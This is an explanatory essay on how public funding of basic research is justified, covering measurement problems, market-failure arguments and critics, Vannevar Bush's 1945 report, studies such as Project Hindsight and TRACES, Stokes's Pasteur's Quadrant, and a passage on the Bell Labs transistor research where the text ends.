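# Justifying Basic Research Whose Payoffs Cannot Be Measured

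## What is basic research, and why can its payoffs not be measured?

Basic research is the pursuit of new knowledge about how things are, without a particular application in mind. Examples include mapping distant galaxies and studying prime numbers. Much of it earns nothing for the people who do it, so they depend heavily on governments, universities and charitable foundations. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) calculate that US government spending on basic research has averaged 0.23 percent of GDP since the late 1940s, compared with 0.14 percent from private sources.

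Defenders of spending on basic research usually point to benefits that come later. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American research during the Second World War, made the best-known version of this argument in a 1945 report to the US government. Sceptics answer that the benefits are unproven and that the money has other uses. The dispute continues in the US, where the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion in its 2026 budget. When that failed, it proposed $4 billion for 2027. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, describes these proposals and complains that nobody has a widely accepted, rigorous way to measure the quality of scientific output.

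### The official definitions

Governments count their research spending by rules from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *Frascati Manual 2015* divides research and development into three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn what underlies the things people observe, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and some new knowledge it produces, to make new products or processes or to improve old ones.

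Work on plastics includes examples of each. Studying how a class of polymerisation reactions behaves under various conditions is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a polymer with particular mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling the process up from the laboratory and working out how to manufacture the polymer and what to make from it are experimental development.

The types differ in the expected use of the results. A study that later proves profitable still counts as basic if nobody had a use in view when it was done. The OECD also warns that the order of the three definitions does not describe a sequence. Development can feed back into basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product. The OECD is warning against the linear model, the view that basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to products.

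The OECD further divides basic research into pure and oriented. Pure basic research is done to gain knowledge, with no effort to apply it. Oriented basic research is meant to produce a broad base of knowledge that will probably help with a recognised problem, such as saving energy, but has no specific use in mind.

### Four obstacles to measurement

The most familiar obstacle is delay. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that business productivity responded clearly only 8 to 15 years after Congress raised research budgets outside defence. Their figure covers all such research, including a good deal that was already close to use. An official who has to justify this year's grants cannot wait that long, and a longer wait gives other causes more time to affect the result.

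Returns are also hard to measure because a few huge successes pay for many failures. Suppose each project costs 1 and has a 1 in 200 chance of returning 1,000, and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 5 for every 1 spent. If a funder looks back on 100 finished projects, the chance that all of them failed is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 61%. So the funder will probably see no successes, even though the programme returns five times its cost on average. There is a 30% chance of exactly one success, which would make the measured return 10, twice the true average. Two or more successes would make it 20 or higher, so no record of 100 projects can show the true average.

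A bad programme is hard to tell from this good one. If only one project in 2,000 returns 1,000 times its cost, the programme loses half its money on average, and 100 projects will produce no success about 95% of the time. A funder who initially thought the two programmes equally likely, and then saw 100 failures, should still put the chance of having the good one at about 39%. The good programme needs roughly 600 projects for a 95% chance of at least one success.

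Real funders, unlike the one in this example, don't know the odds. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), the economist Richard Nelson looked back on his career studying research and observed that in many cases the people involved had not even imagined the path events took, let alone given it a probability.

A third difficulty is that the benefits go to people who never paid for the research. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes how discoveries "spill over" to other firms, which raises the return to society but not to the discoverer. A laboratory's accounts therefore omit most of the benefits an outsider would want to count. Finding the rest would require tracing every user of an idea, and everyone who used what those users made, over decades.

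The last obstacle to measurement is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the funder had not paid for the research. If a rival group would have made the same discovery a year later, the grant only brought the discovery forward by a year. In *Exploring Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research, Development and Innovation Infrastructures*, Florio, Forte and colleagues (2016) therefore count every cost and benefit of a laboratory relative to what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe.

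One ingenious attempt to estimate these payoffs examined grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy summarises work with Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat that used old peer-review scores to identify the grants a 40% smaller agency would have refused between 1980 and 2007. The team then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved this century. Fourteen drugs had patents that directly acknowledged support from such a grant, while more than half of all the drugs had patents that cited at least one publication funded by one. The gap between those counts shows how hard the payoffs are to measure, because a citation shows that a drug's inventors knew of a finding, but not that they needed it or that nobody else would have supplied it.

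### Why a high average settles little

Economists can avoid some of these problems by studying research in bulk. Luck evens out over many decades and thousands of projects, and national productivity rises whoever receives the benefit. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined the postwar budgets of five large American agencies, identified changes in research funding that did not seem to be responses to the state of the economy, and tracked productivity afterwards. They estimated the return on government research outside defence at 140 to 210 percent. Their results for defence research were inconclusive. In a later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2026), they found these figures broadly in line with earlier estimates for private research and for research as a whole.

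That is strong evidence for the total return on research but weak evidence for the return on any part of it. An average return of 5 could mean that every field returns 5, or that half the fields return 10 and the other half nothing. Fieldhouse and Mertens say that their method cannot identify the effects of individual programmes. Their figure also combines basic research with applied research and development, and the largest share of the extra money they studied went to NASA, the space agency. Because the figure largely reflects spending on space and medicine, it gives little guidance on whether to fund number theory.

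Advocates still apply findings about research as a whole to basic research in particular. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, cites the study in a brief that urges "bold, curiosity-driven basic research". The board may well be right to urge it, but the study does not isolate research of that kind. An essay on BBVA OpenMind points out that even if everyone agrees that science brings unexpected benefits, this gives no guide to how large its budget should be or how to divide it between fields.

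### The market-failure argument

Nelson argued in 1959 that private money would supply too little research, and Kenneth Arrow made the argument more fully three years later. Both had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Their argument is based on the nature of knowledge as an economic good, so it does not depend on measuring any particular benefit and can be made even if nobody can measure the benefits.

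Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information and begins with risk. By definition, nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs. A firm could in principle insure against failure, but nobody sells such policies because a fully insured researcher has little reason to succeed. A very large company can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by funding many small projects. Firms therefore tend to avoid risky research even when its expected return is good.

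Producers of information also have difficulty capturing the reward. Information is costly to produce but cheap to reproduce, so the first buyer can become a competing seller. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagines an inventor who discovers that a metal resists high heat. No court could administer a complete patent on this discovery, because it would have to collect a fee from everyone who used the metal for that reason, every chemist whom the discovery prompted to test related metals, and everyone who benefited from what those chemists found.

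One person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else (economists call such goods non-rivalrous), so once an idea exists, the best price for it is zero, apart from the cost of passing it on. But the inventor earns nothing at that price, and any higher price excludes some people who could have used the idea. Private research can therefore cover its costs only by restricting the use of what it produces.

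Basic research suffers most from these problems because its output is used mainly in further research, where value is hardest to foresee and fees are hardest to collect. Arrow concluded that the government, or another body not guided by profit and loss, should pay for it. He thought the best anyone could do in deciding how much to spend was probably to estimate average past returns and spend roughly in line with them, which brings back the problem with averages.

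Spillovers alone do not prove that firms do too little research. Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?* points out that a firm will go ahead with a project if its own gains cover its costs, regardless of who else benefits. Firms do too little research only if some projects are worth their cost to society as a whole but not to any single firm. Nobody can list these projects in advance, but they are most likely to be in basic research because its uses are so widely scattered.

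### Kealey's objection

Terence Kealey, a biochemist and longtime critic of public science funding, disputes the premise that copying is cheap. In Cato Unbound's *The Case against Public Science* (2013), he cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied 48 products copied by rival firms and found that copying cost on average 65% as much as the original invention. Much scientific skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot get it from reading. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of a type of laser in 1971, nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone. A firm that wants to copy must therefore maintain its own research, and Kealey counts the cost of that research as the remaining 35%, which makes copying as expensive as inventing. He thinks this is why companies pay for some basic research themselves.

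Kealey also appeals to history. Britain led the world in the 19th century and the United States in the 20th, and both rose while their governments left science largely alone. In 1940, private sources provided $265 million of the $346 million that Americans spent on research and development. The wars brought large public budgets, but long-run growth stayed at about 2% a year. An OECD study of 21 countries between 1971 and 1998 found that private research raised growth and public research did not. Kealey argues that public money crowds out private money that would have done more good.

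The argument about copying is weaker than it looks, because Mansfield's figure concerns industrial products, not scientific findings. The 35% is only what remains after subtracting 65%, not a measurement, and a research staff that can copy one discovery can copy many. Nelson replied in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the case for public funding does not depend on copying being cheap. Even where a firm can keep basic knowledge to itself, society loses when access is restricted. The case does not depend on the linear model either, which Nelson agreed describes most technology poorly. He also agreed with Kealey on much else, including that government attempts to build particular civilian technologies had mostly been expensive failures. But he noted that large electronics companies had cut their basic research once global competitors could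 profit from it, as one would expect from the market-failure argument.

Kealey's historical argument also depends on a counterfactual, because steady growth shows that public science did nothing only if growth would have been just as steady without it. Newer evidence points against crowding out. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research spending rose slightly after increases in public research outside defence. But the question remains open, and Damrich, Kealey and Ricketts (2022) still maintain in *Crowding in and crowding out within a contribution good model of research* that the extra growth such an effect should bring is hard to find in long-run data.

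The political scientist David Guston disputes the history itself. In Cato Unbound's *State will always need science* (2013), he accepts that science is not a pure public good, but points out that the supposedly hands-off American state of the 19th century paid for coastal and geological surveys, army engineering and the land-grant colleges. He argues that without public funding, research would continue, but only on questions that private sponsors cared about. This is a good reply to Kealey, but it does little to defend curiosity-driven research, in which the researchers choose the questions, because nearly everything on Guston's list served a purpose that the state had named. He also thinks universities already give curiosity too much weight.

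Kealey has since developed a subtler position with the economist Martin Ricketts. Kealey and Ricketts (2014), in *Modelling science as a contribution good*, describe research as a club whose members benefit from one another's findings only if they contribute some of their own. The danger in such a club is too few members, whereas in the standard theory it is too many free riders. Kealey and Ricketts (2020), in *Innovative Economic Growth*, acknowledge that governments may still have reason to fund some research, such as work on rare diseases, and that their model does not prove that markets produce the best amount of research. One could also argue from their model that if a young field needs a critical mass before anyone gains by joining it, a public grant might help it reach that point.

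The theory still supports a presumption that markets leave some worthwhile basic research undone. It cannot establish how much or in which fields, and it does not guarantee that officials will choose well. Nelson himself came to think it one-sided to explain universities merely as a remedy for something markets do badly.

### Later use and knowledge itself

Nelson, Arrow and Kealey treat knowledge as a means to something else, mostly economic growth. Many defences of basic research do the same. They may point to new medicines or to instruments that proved useful for other purposes, or they may treat an early grant as a real option, which gives the funder the right to invest later without the obligation. All these arguments depend on claims about what happens after the research. Those claims are hard to test because benefits are delayed and scattered, successes are rare, and no one can observe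 what would have happened without the research.

Other defenders say that knowledge is worth having whether or not anyone uses it. The essay on BBVA OpenMind raises the question of what purely economic case anyone could make for the Hubble Space Telescope, and many people who could not make one are glad that the telescope exists. Florio and colleagues include this kind of value in their accounting by separating use benefits, which go to scientists, students, firms and visitors, from non-use benefits, the value people place on discovery for its own sake. Non-use benefits include existence value, which is what people would pay for something to exist even though they will never use it.

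A defence of this sort avoids most of the trouble with measurement, because the benefit comes from the discovery itself and does not depend on an application. Anyone who offers it must still explain why taxpayers who do not value knowledge for its own sake should pay for it, and why they should pay for this piece of knowledge rather than another. The OECD's label "pure basic research" describes the researcher's aim, so it does not settle which defence a funder is relying on. A government may fund such research solely for the sake of future industries.

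## Does technology grow out of basic science, as Vannevar Bush argued?

In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush what the government should do after the war to release wartime scientific secrets, fight disease, aid public and private research, and find young scientific talent. Bush's July 1945 reply, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), proposed a new federal agency to pay for basic research in universities, colleges and research institutes. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) five years later, and American scientists have defended their budgets with versions of his argument ever since.

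### The argument of 1945

Bush spread his reasoning over several short chapters. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. New products, weapons and medical treatments depend on new basic knowledge.
2. Basic research does badly wherever people expect quick practical results from it.
3. Industry will not pay for enough of it, because the work is not commercial.
4. Health, jobs and national security are the government's business.
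5. The government should therefore pay for basic research and leave scientists free to choose their subjects and methods.

Bush called basic research "scientific capital", a fund on which every practical application draws, and "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that some fraction of the work was statistically certain to prove highly useful, though nobody could predict the results of any one investigation. American engineers had built on European discoveries in the 19th century, he argued, but Europe was now in ruins. A country that relied on others for new basic knowledge, he warned, would fall behind in industry and trade.

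These claims vary in strength. Few people would deny Bush's claim that industry would "eventually stagnate" if everyone neglected basic research for long enough. It is much harder to show that basic research is a pacemaker, meaning that it sets the speed of technical progress. The argument about Europe is weaker still as a general principle. By Bush's own account, the United States had grown rich on imported science, and he gives little evidence that this would no longer work.

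A committee that advised Bush made a stronger version of the claim about practical pressure in its report, which he included as an appendix. It described a "perverse law" by which "applied research invariably drives out pure". The spending figures that Bush printed don't show this. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million to $309 million. University research also rose, from $20 million to $31 million, while spending by the endowed research institutes slipped from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Basic research was losing share because applied research was growing faster. This could have happened because applied research was driving out basic research, or simply because firms had discovered that laboratories were profitable.

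The same committee estimated that industry spent about $9 million a year on pure research before the war, out of a national total of roughly $40 million. So Bush's claim has to be that industry would spend too little rather than nothing, which is the market-failure argument that Nelson and Arrow later worked out.

Bush set out five principles for the new agency. It should have stable funding over several years. People who understood research should run it. It should give grants to outside institutions and run no laboratories itself. It should leave control of staff, methods and subjects to those institutions, a point he called "of the utmost importance". It should answer to the President and Congress. He thought the agency would need $10 million a year at first and about $50 million a year later.

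The war was an awkward precedent for the freedom Bush wanted in the search for new knowledge, since the government had organised the work on radar and penicillin. Bush replied that wartime projects had mostly applied knowledge scientists had accumulated earlier. "We have been living on our fat," he wrote. He also gave the government full credit for getting penicillin to the troops quickly. He was content to see the development of discoveries managed, because he thought public coordination very effective at that stage.

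### The committee behind the report

A committee under Isaiah Bowman, a geographer and university president, wrote the appendix with the perverse law. Backhouse and Maas (2017), in *A Road Not Taken*, reconstruct its meetings from the papers of its staff. Its members included the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Edwin Land of Polaroid. At the time, Senator Harley Kilgore was promoting a rival plan for a science foundation whose board would represent various interest groups. The foundation would spread money around the country and treat the results of the research as public property. Bush and his allies regarded this as political interference.

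Backhouse and Maas found a real quarrel within the committee, which historians have often described as a group of Bush's friends who agreed with him. Rabi reported that at least 75 percent of the 600 people at the Radiation Laboratory, MIT's wartime centre for radar research, would like to stay on in a similar setting. He thought scientists could work on a set problem and still be free in how they tackled it. The economist Paul Samuelson, the committee's assistant secretary, thought central laboratories were more productive than grants to universities and wrote that science was too important to be left to scientists. Henry Guerlac, who led the research staff, had written his thesis on the scientists of 17th- and 18th-century France, who did creative work under close state direction. Other members warned of a "federal octopus" reaching into the universities. Bowman told Bush that about half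 the committee, himself included, would refuse to sign without a preface against central control.

Bush's most famous phrase came from this committee. A subcommittee under the economist Rupert Maclaurin wrote that "pure research is the pacemaker of modern technological progress." It described a new product as the last stage of a long chain that began with the discovery of scientific principles and passed through invention, development and testing. Maclaurin's example was radio, a large employer that had not existed as an industry in 1919.

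The perverse law rested on a projection that the ratio of pure to applied spending would fall from 1:5 before the war to 1:7 in 1947. Backhouse and Maas point out that much depended on how the committee defined pure research. It had tied pure research to universities, so it counted fundamental work in company laboratories as applied. If it had counted that work as basic, it might have concluded that firms were making up for what universities lacked.

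### Did anyone believe in the linear model?

Many later writers credit Bush with the linear model, the idea of a fixed sequence from basic research to products, usually in order to reject it. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that everyone knew the model was dead and called it "economically naive and simplistic in the extreme" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). The White House also rejected it in a 2026 report.

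Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, observes that nobody had documented where the linear model came from, and that people who used or attacked it rarely cited a source. He gives much of the credit for it to Maclaurin, who spent the 1940s and 1950s analysing innovation as a series of steps. Leyden and Menter (2018), in *The legacy and promise of Vannevar Bush*, go further in defending Bush. They conclude from his life and other writings that he thought basic and applied research contributed to each other, and that the government's main job was to bring the two together.

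Bush's 1945 report gives some support to each side. He says that science helps the nation only "as a member of a team", that some small firms never benefit from basic research, and that much government research falls between basic and applied. But he also says that new products rest on principles that come from "the purest realms of science", and he says almost nothing about what science gets from technology. Someone who read only the report would reasonably conclude that he believed in the linear model.

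The historian David Edgerton titled a 2004 chapter *"The Linear Model" Did Not Exist*. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, he remarks that no academic "would be seen dead" defending the model, although popular histories of invention still assume it. A passage reproduced in the online note *Linear model of innovation* makes the similar complaint that critics attacked the model far more fiercely than anyone had upheld it and that a clear statement of it is hard to find.

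There is at least one clear statement, though, in the second annual report of the NSF. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes the report, which lists basic research, applied research and development and adds that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". Without basic research, the agency warned, technology would be limited to minor refinements of obsolete processes. The NSF had an obvious interest in saying so, but Bush's report had also led to its creation, and I. Bernard Cohen, a historian on the Bowman Committee's staff, recalled that most scientists of the time thought the sequence self-evident.

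*In defence of the linear model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2010) accepts some of the criticisms but argues that many rest on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions. The paper has a point. Critics tend to refute the claim that every invention begins with a scientific discovery, but a case for funding science doesn't need that claim. It is enough if a good share of valuable technology depends on earlier research that had no application in view. Electric power is the standard example, since nobody could have built the industry without knowing about electromagnetism. One example can't show how large that share is, however. Two groups of American researchers tried to measure it in the 1960s.

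### Weapons and the pill

In 1965 the Department of Defense set out to learn which research had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams looked for science and technology that earlier equipment for the same job had not used. They traced each improvement back to "events", which they defined as the appearance of a new idea together with the work that first examined or tested it. They had about three months for each system, considered only contributions made since the Second World War, and found 710 events.

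Of these, 61 percent were aimed at a specific weapon requirement. More than 85 percent of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91 percent of the events were technology and 9 percent science, and that only 0.3 percent were basic research with no military need behind it. There was little evidence in these weapons for Bush's claim that basic research sets the pace of technological progress.

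An early version of the findings had already caused an uproar in 1966, as an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) recounts. The NSF funded its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Its researchers traced 341 events behind five innovations, including the birth control pill and the video recorder. They classified about 70 percent of the events as non-mission research, meaning work that scientists did for the sake of knowledge, without regard to the eventual product.

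Both sponsors had a stake in the results. The Defense Department's study made its own management look good, and the NSF depended on support for basic research. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the military's findings. But the two teams counted different things, which is enough to explain the gap between 0.3 percent and 70 percent even if both were honest.

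The TRACES and Hindsight researchers looked back over different periods. The TRACES researchers followed their innovations back for many decades, and according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70 percent of their non-mission events and 38 percent of their mission-oriented events had happened more than 20 years before the innovation. If they had stopped at 20 years, about as far back as the Hindsight teams went, they would have kept 30 percent of the non-mission events and 62 percent of the mission-oriented ones, and non-mission research would have made up roughly half of the total instead of 70 percent. The Hindsight teams also saw this delay in their own data. Basic research on an assigned problem reached a weapon in about nine years, whereas some undirected research took 20 or more.

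So the shorter period explains part of the disagreement, but not the whole gap between 70 percent and almost nothing. The choice of baseline matters more. The Hindsight teams counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked. A missile's designers rely on Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism, but so did the designers of the previous missile, so those theories could never appear among the 710 events. This is a sensible way to measure what recent spending had bought, but it leaves out most of what Bush meant by capital.

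The teams also sorted events differently. According to the magazine's comparison, the TRACES scheme could count the development of a new material or the first demonstration of a new concept as either mission or non-mission research. People who classify such work by the scientist's aim will often disagree with those who classify it by the sponsor's. And the Hindsight teams studied only military equipment, while many of the TRACES cases were civilian.

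Both studies also gave every event the same weight, so the discovery of a physical law counts as much as a successful test of a new valve. Percentages of events are therefore a poor measure of how much any kind of research contributed. In the final report of Project Hindsight, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that its teams had not examined the role of basic science. It noted that basic researchers also contributed by teaching the people who later became inventors, which the count missed. The Office did conclude, with fairly good support from its data, that engineers put knowledge to use faster when they have a definite problem to solve.

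### Where medical advances came from

The best-known medical study came from Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps in 1976. According to *In Defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010), an account by the advocacy group Speaking of Research, they took the ten leading clinical advances of the previous 30 years in treating the heart and lungs. With the help of physicians and other consultants, they examined 4,000 articles to find those essential to the advances. Of these key articles, 41 percent reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62 percent reported basic research.

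The 62 percent figure is the wrong one to cite as evidence for curiosity-driven research. If 62 percent of the articles were basic and only 41 percent lacked a clinical aim, then at least 21 percent were both basic and clinically motivated. Comroe and Dripps sorted research by its content, so a physiologist who hoped to help patients by studying how the lungs exchange gases could count as a basic researcher. The Hindsight teams would have classified the same work as directed research.

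Advocates cited it anyway, and in 1987 the medical editor Richard Smith called the study itself unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) attempted one in *From Bedside to Bench*, which covered a different field, the intensive care of newborn babies. They tried to follow the original procedure but concluded that it was neither reliable nor valid, and that nobody could repeat it as Comroe and Dripps had reported it. Instead, they asked experts to pick the five most important advances in the field, then used publication databases to find the research behind them. By this method, only 2 to 21 percent of that research was basic, and it preceded the advances by about 17 years.

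Grant and colleagues rightly warned against making too much of their own numbers. Databases trace research through the references in papers, and clinicians mostly cite other clinicians. Once a finding is in the textbooks, researchers stop citing it, however much a treatment depends on it. The study therefore doesn't prove that the true share is below 21 percent, but it does show that Comroe and Dripps's figure of 62 percent was never firm. At the time, British research councils had raised basic research from 42 to 61 percent of their civil research spending within seven years. Grant and colleagues doubted that Comroe and Dripps had caused that shift, but they thought the Comroe and Dripps study was far too weak to support it.

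### Patents that cite papers

Researchers can now trace millions of references by computer, so they no longer have to rely on a handful of chosen success stories. In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones published the most direct test of Bush's argument, using 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They counted the steps between each patent and the nearest article. A patent that cites an article is one step away, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 percent of patents lead back to an article, and that 80 percent of articles cited at least once lead forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps.

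Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Science as a Public Good*, asked which research people outside science use. They linked 2.7 million papers to 1.3 million patents that cite them, and searched government documents and news reports. Patents disproportionately cite the papers that scientists value. Of the papers published between 2005 and 2014 and cited in patents, 10.5 percent were in the top 1 percent of their field by scientific citations, about ten times what chance would produce. This weakens the complaint that scientists, left to judge one another, reward work that nobody else wants.

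The same team compared 294 subfields and found that use of their research in patents, news and government documents together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in public funding per paper. They read this as a sign that public funding goes to fields whose research the public uses. But the funding could equally be causing the use, because a well-funded field can afford the large studies that other people cite. The data also don't separate basic from applied research, so they are better evidence for funding science in general than for Bush's argument.

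All these studies depend on what a citation means. As with the drug patents linked to NIH grants, a citation does not prove that the inventor needed the research. It may not even prove that the inventor knew of it, because American applicants have a legal duty to disclose earlier work that bears on their claims, and patent examiners also add references. Longer chains of citations are weaker evidence. If half of all citations showed that one work really drew on another, and the links were independent, all three links in a chain of three would do so only one time in eight.

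Citations also miss much of science's influence on invention. Few inventors cite the textbook they learned from, the instrument a physicist built for another purpose, or the doctoral training of their staff, and many technologies are never patented. Citation counts can therefore overstate or understate how much inventions draw on science. They show that the two are closely connected, but not how much technology would be lost if a government funded less basic research.

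### How often does research surprise people?

Another of Bush's reasons for leaving scientists alone was that many of the most important discoveries had come from experiments "undertaken with very different purposes in mind". He thought progress against heart disease or cancer would probably come from work on unrelated subjects. If useful results come from unexpected research, a funder who pays only for work with a visible use will miss them.

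Many examples of basic research have led to useful technology. In her foreword to the 2020 edition of Bush's report, the NSF's director, France Córdova, mentions the Golden Goose Awards, which honour research whose benefits were not obvious at first. But such awards cover only successes. To judge whether aimless research is worthwhile, one also needs to know how much of it produced nothing useful.

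Comroe and Dripps's figure of 41 percent has the same weakness, because it is a share of successful research only. If 60 percent of all medical papers had lacked a clinical aim, papers with an aim would have been about twice as likely to prove essential, which would be evidence against Bush's view. If only 25 percent had lacked one, papers without an aim would have been about twice as likely to prove essential, which would support his view. We cannot tell from the study which case is closer to the truth.

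Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided the problem in 2017 by starting from research grants rather than from successes. They looked for patents linked to grants that the National Institutes of Health had made over 27 years. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic grants were as likely as applied ones to be cited in a patent.

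This is probably the best evidence on Bush's side, since it suggests that funders lose little practical value by paying for work with no immediate use. Apart from the usual doubts about citations, the evidence is limited because every grant came from an agency with a medical mission, whose reviewers had already picked the proposals they thought most promising. A "basic" grant from such an agency might fund a study of how cells divide. The result can't be extended to astronomy or number theory, where much less of the work is close to any industry.

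Applied work can also produce surprises. An engineer trying to fix a product can stumble on a new phenomenon just as a physicist can. Unexpected results are a reason to let people follow up what they find and to support many lines of work at once, but they don't show whether research should begin without a practical aim.

### When the technology came first

Sometimes technology leads to basic science, the reverse of the order Bush described. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked, in 1824, how much work one could get from a given amount of heat. His answer helped to found thermodynamics. The Harvard scientist Lawrence Henderson joked that the steam engine had done more for science than science had done for the steam engine. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime colleague of Bush, replied that such inventions "do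 not belong to science", so students could learn little about scientific method from them. That may be a good reason to leave them out of a science course, but it does not support Bush's argument about where technology comes from.

More recent cases come from company laboratories. Edgerton (2008) points out that industrial firms pioneered the scientific study of photography, metals and semiconductors, and that universities followed. The managers of such laboratories had made the same point long before 1945. Godin and Schauz (2016), in *The Changing Identity of Research*, quote Kenneth Mees, who ran research at the film company Eastman Kodak and wanted his staff to work mainly on "the fundamental theory of the subject", because almost any branch of physics or chemistry might eventually matter to industry. In 1914 he predicted that progress in all branches of science would come from industrial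 laboratories, though he made an exception for the "non-paying" branches, which he left to governments and philanthropists.

Technology can still depend on science. Thermodynamics grew out of engines, and Rudolf Diesel later used it to design a better one. But these cases undermine Bush's belief that practical pressure is bad for basic research. Carnot was studying a machine that people already used, and Kodak's scientists worked for a firm that sold film. If practical problems are a good source of scientific questions, a government that shields its scientists from those problems may leave them with fewer good questions to study. The political scientist Donald Stokes centred his alternative to Bush on research of this kind, which seeks fundamental understanding with a practical use in mind.

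## Can research be driven by curiosity and by use at once?

Louis Pasteur worked on diseases of silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and the spoilage of milk, wine and vinegar. He also wanted to understand these processes at the most fundamental level, and his work laid the foundations of microbiology. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, a lecture on the ideas in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, argues that Pasteur has no single place on the usual scale from basic to applied research. His interest in understanding puts him at the basic end, and his interest in use puts him at the applied end. Placing him in the middle would wrongly imply that he was only half interested in each goal.

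### Two questions instead of one scale

Stokes replaced the scale with two questions. Does the research seek fundamental understanding? Do considerations of use inspire it? The answers give four cells:

| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not** | Unnamed (a guide to birds) | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

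Bohr was looking for a model of the atom, with no immediate use in mind. Edison wanted to sell electric light and, by Stokes's account, never gave his staff five minutes to think about the deeper meaning of what they found. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, noticed an electrical effect now named after him, wrote it down and went back to work. Nathan Rosenberg suggested that if Edison had followed it up, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron.

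Stokes never named the fourth cell, but he said it was not empty. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's example, the systematic research on markings and species behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. Researchers who do this kind of work are curious about particular things and have neither a general theory nor an application in view.

If a project gets one score from 0 to 10 for its interest in understanding and another for use, the single scale requires the two to add up to 10. Pasteur deserves a high score for both and the bird guide a low score for both, so neither fits. The single scale also makes Bush's worry about practical pressure true by definition, since any project that becomes more practical must become less fundamental. If understanding and use are judged separately, the worry becomes a claim about how scientists behave,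 and Pasteur is a counterexample.

Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends", and the OECD defines it similarly. By that standard, use-inspired basic research is a contradiction in terms. Stokes replies that Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws, and that later readers mistook his remark about motives for a definition. The OECD also has a category of oriented basic research, but it covers only part of what Pasteur did, because he often had a specific use in mind.

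Stokes also mentions Irving Langmuir, who, like Pasteur, had both aims. Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric, which no scientist had seen before they appeared in the technology. He won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the same work gave the company valuable patents. Stokes's examples are all famous successes, so they show that the two aims can go together but not how often a practical aim helps.

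### Two hard cases from Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, demonstrated the first transistor in December 1947. Transistors amplify and switch electrical signals, and replaced bulky vacuum tubes in computers. In *Transistor technology evokes new physics*, Shockley (1956) recalls that when he joined the company in 1936, the research director, Mervin Kelly, told him he hoped electronics would replace the metal contacts in telephone exchanges. Kelly did not make this an order. In *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*, Hoddeson quotes Foster Nix, a physicist in the same group, who remembered being told, "You do whatever you please".

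The programme that led to the transistor began in 1946 and studied semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. Bardeen (1956), in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, says its general aim was to understand these materials as fully as possible on the basis of atomic theory. He adds that their growing use in electronic devices was an important reason for choosing them. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, found that the early project reports gave advancing knowledge as the purpose and listed possible devices only as "for instances".

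William Shockley nonetheless hoped to build an amplifier. He reasoned that an external electric field should change the number of electrons free to move through a thin film of semiconductor, and so control the current. The experiments failed. Even when the effect went in the right direction, it was about a thousandth of the size he had calculated. John Bardeen suggested that the electrons were being trapped at the surface, and the group turned to studying surfaces, partly to test his theory and partly to find a way around the problem.

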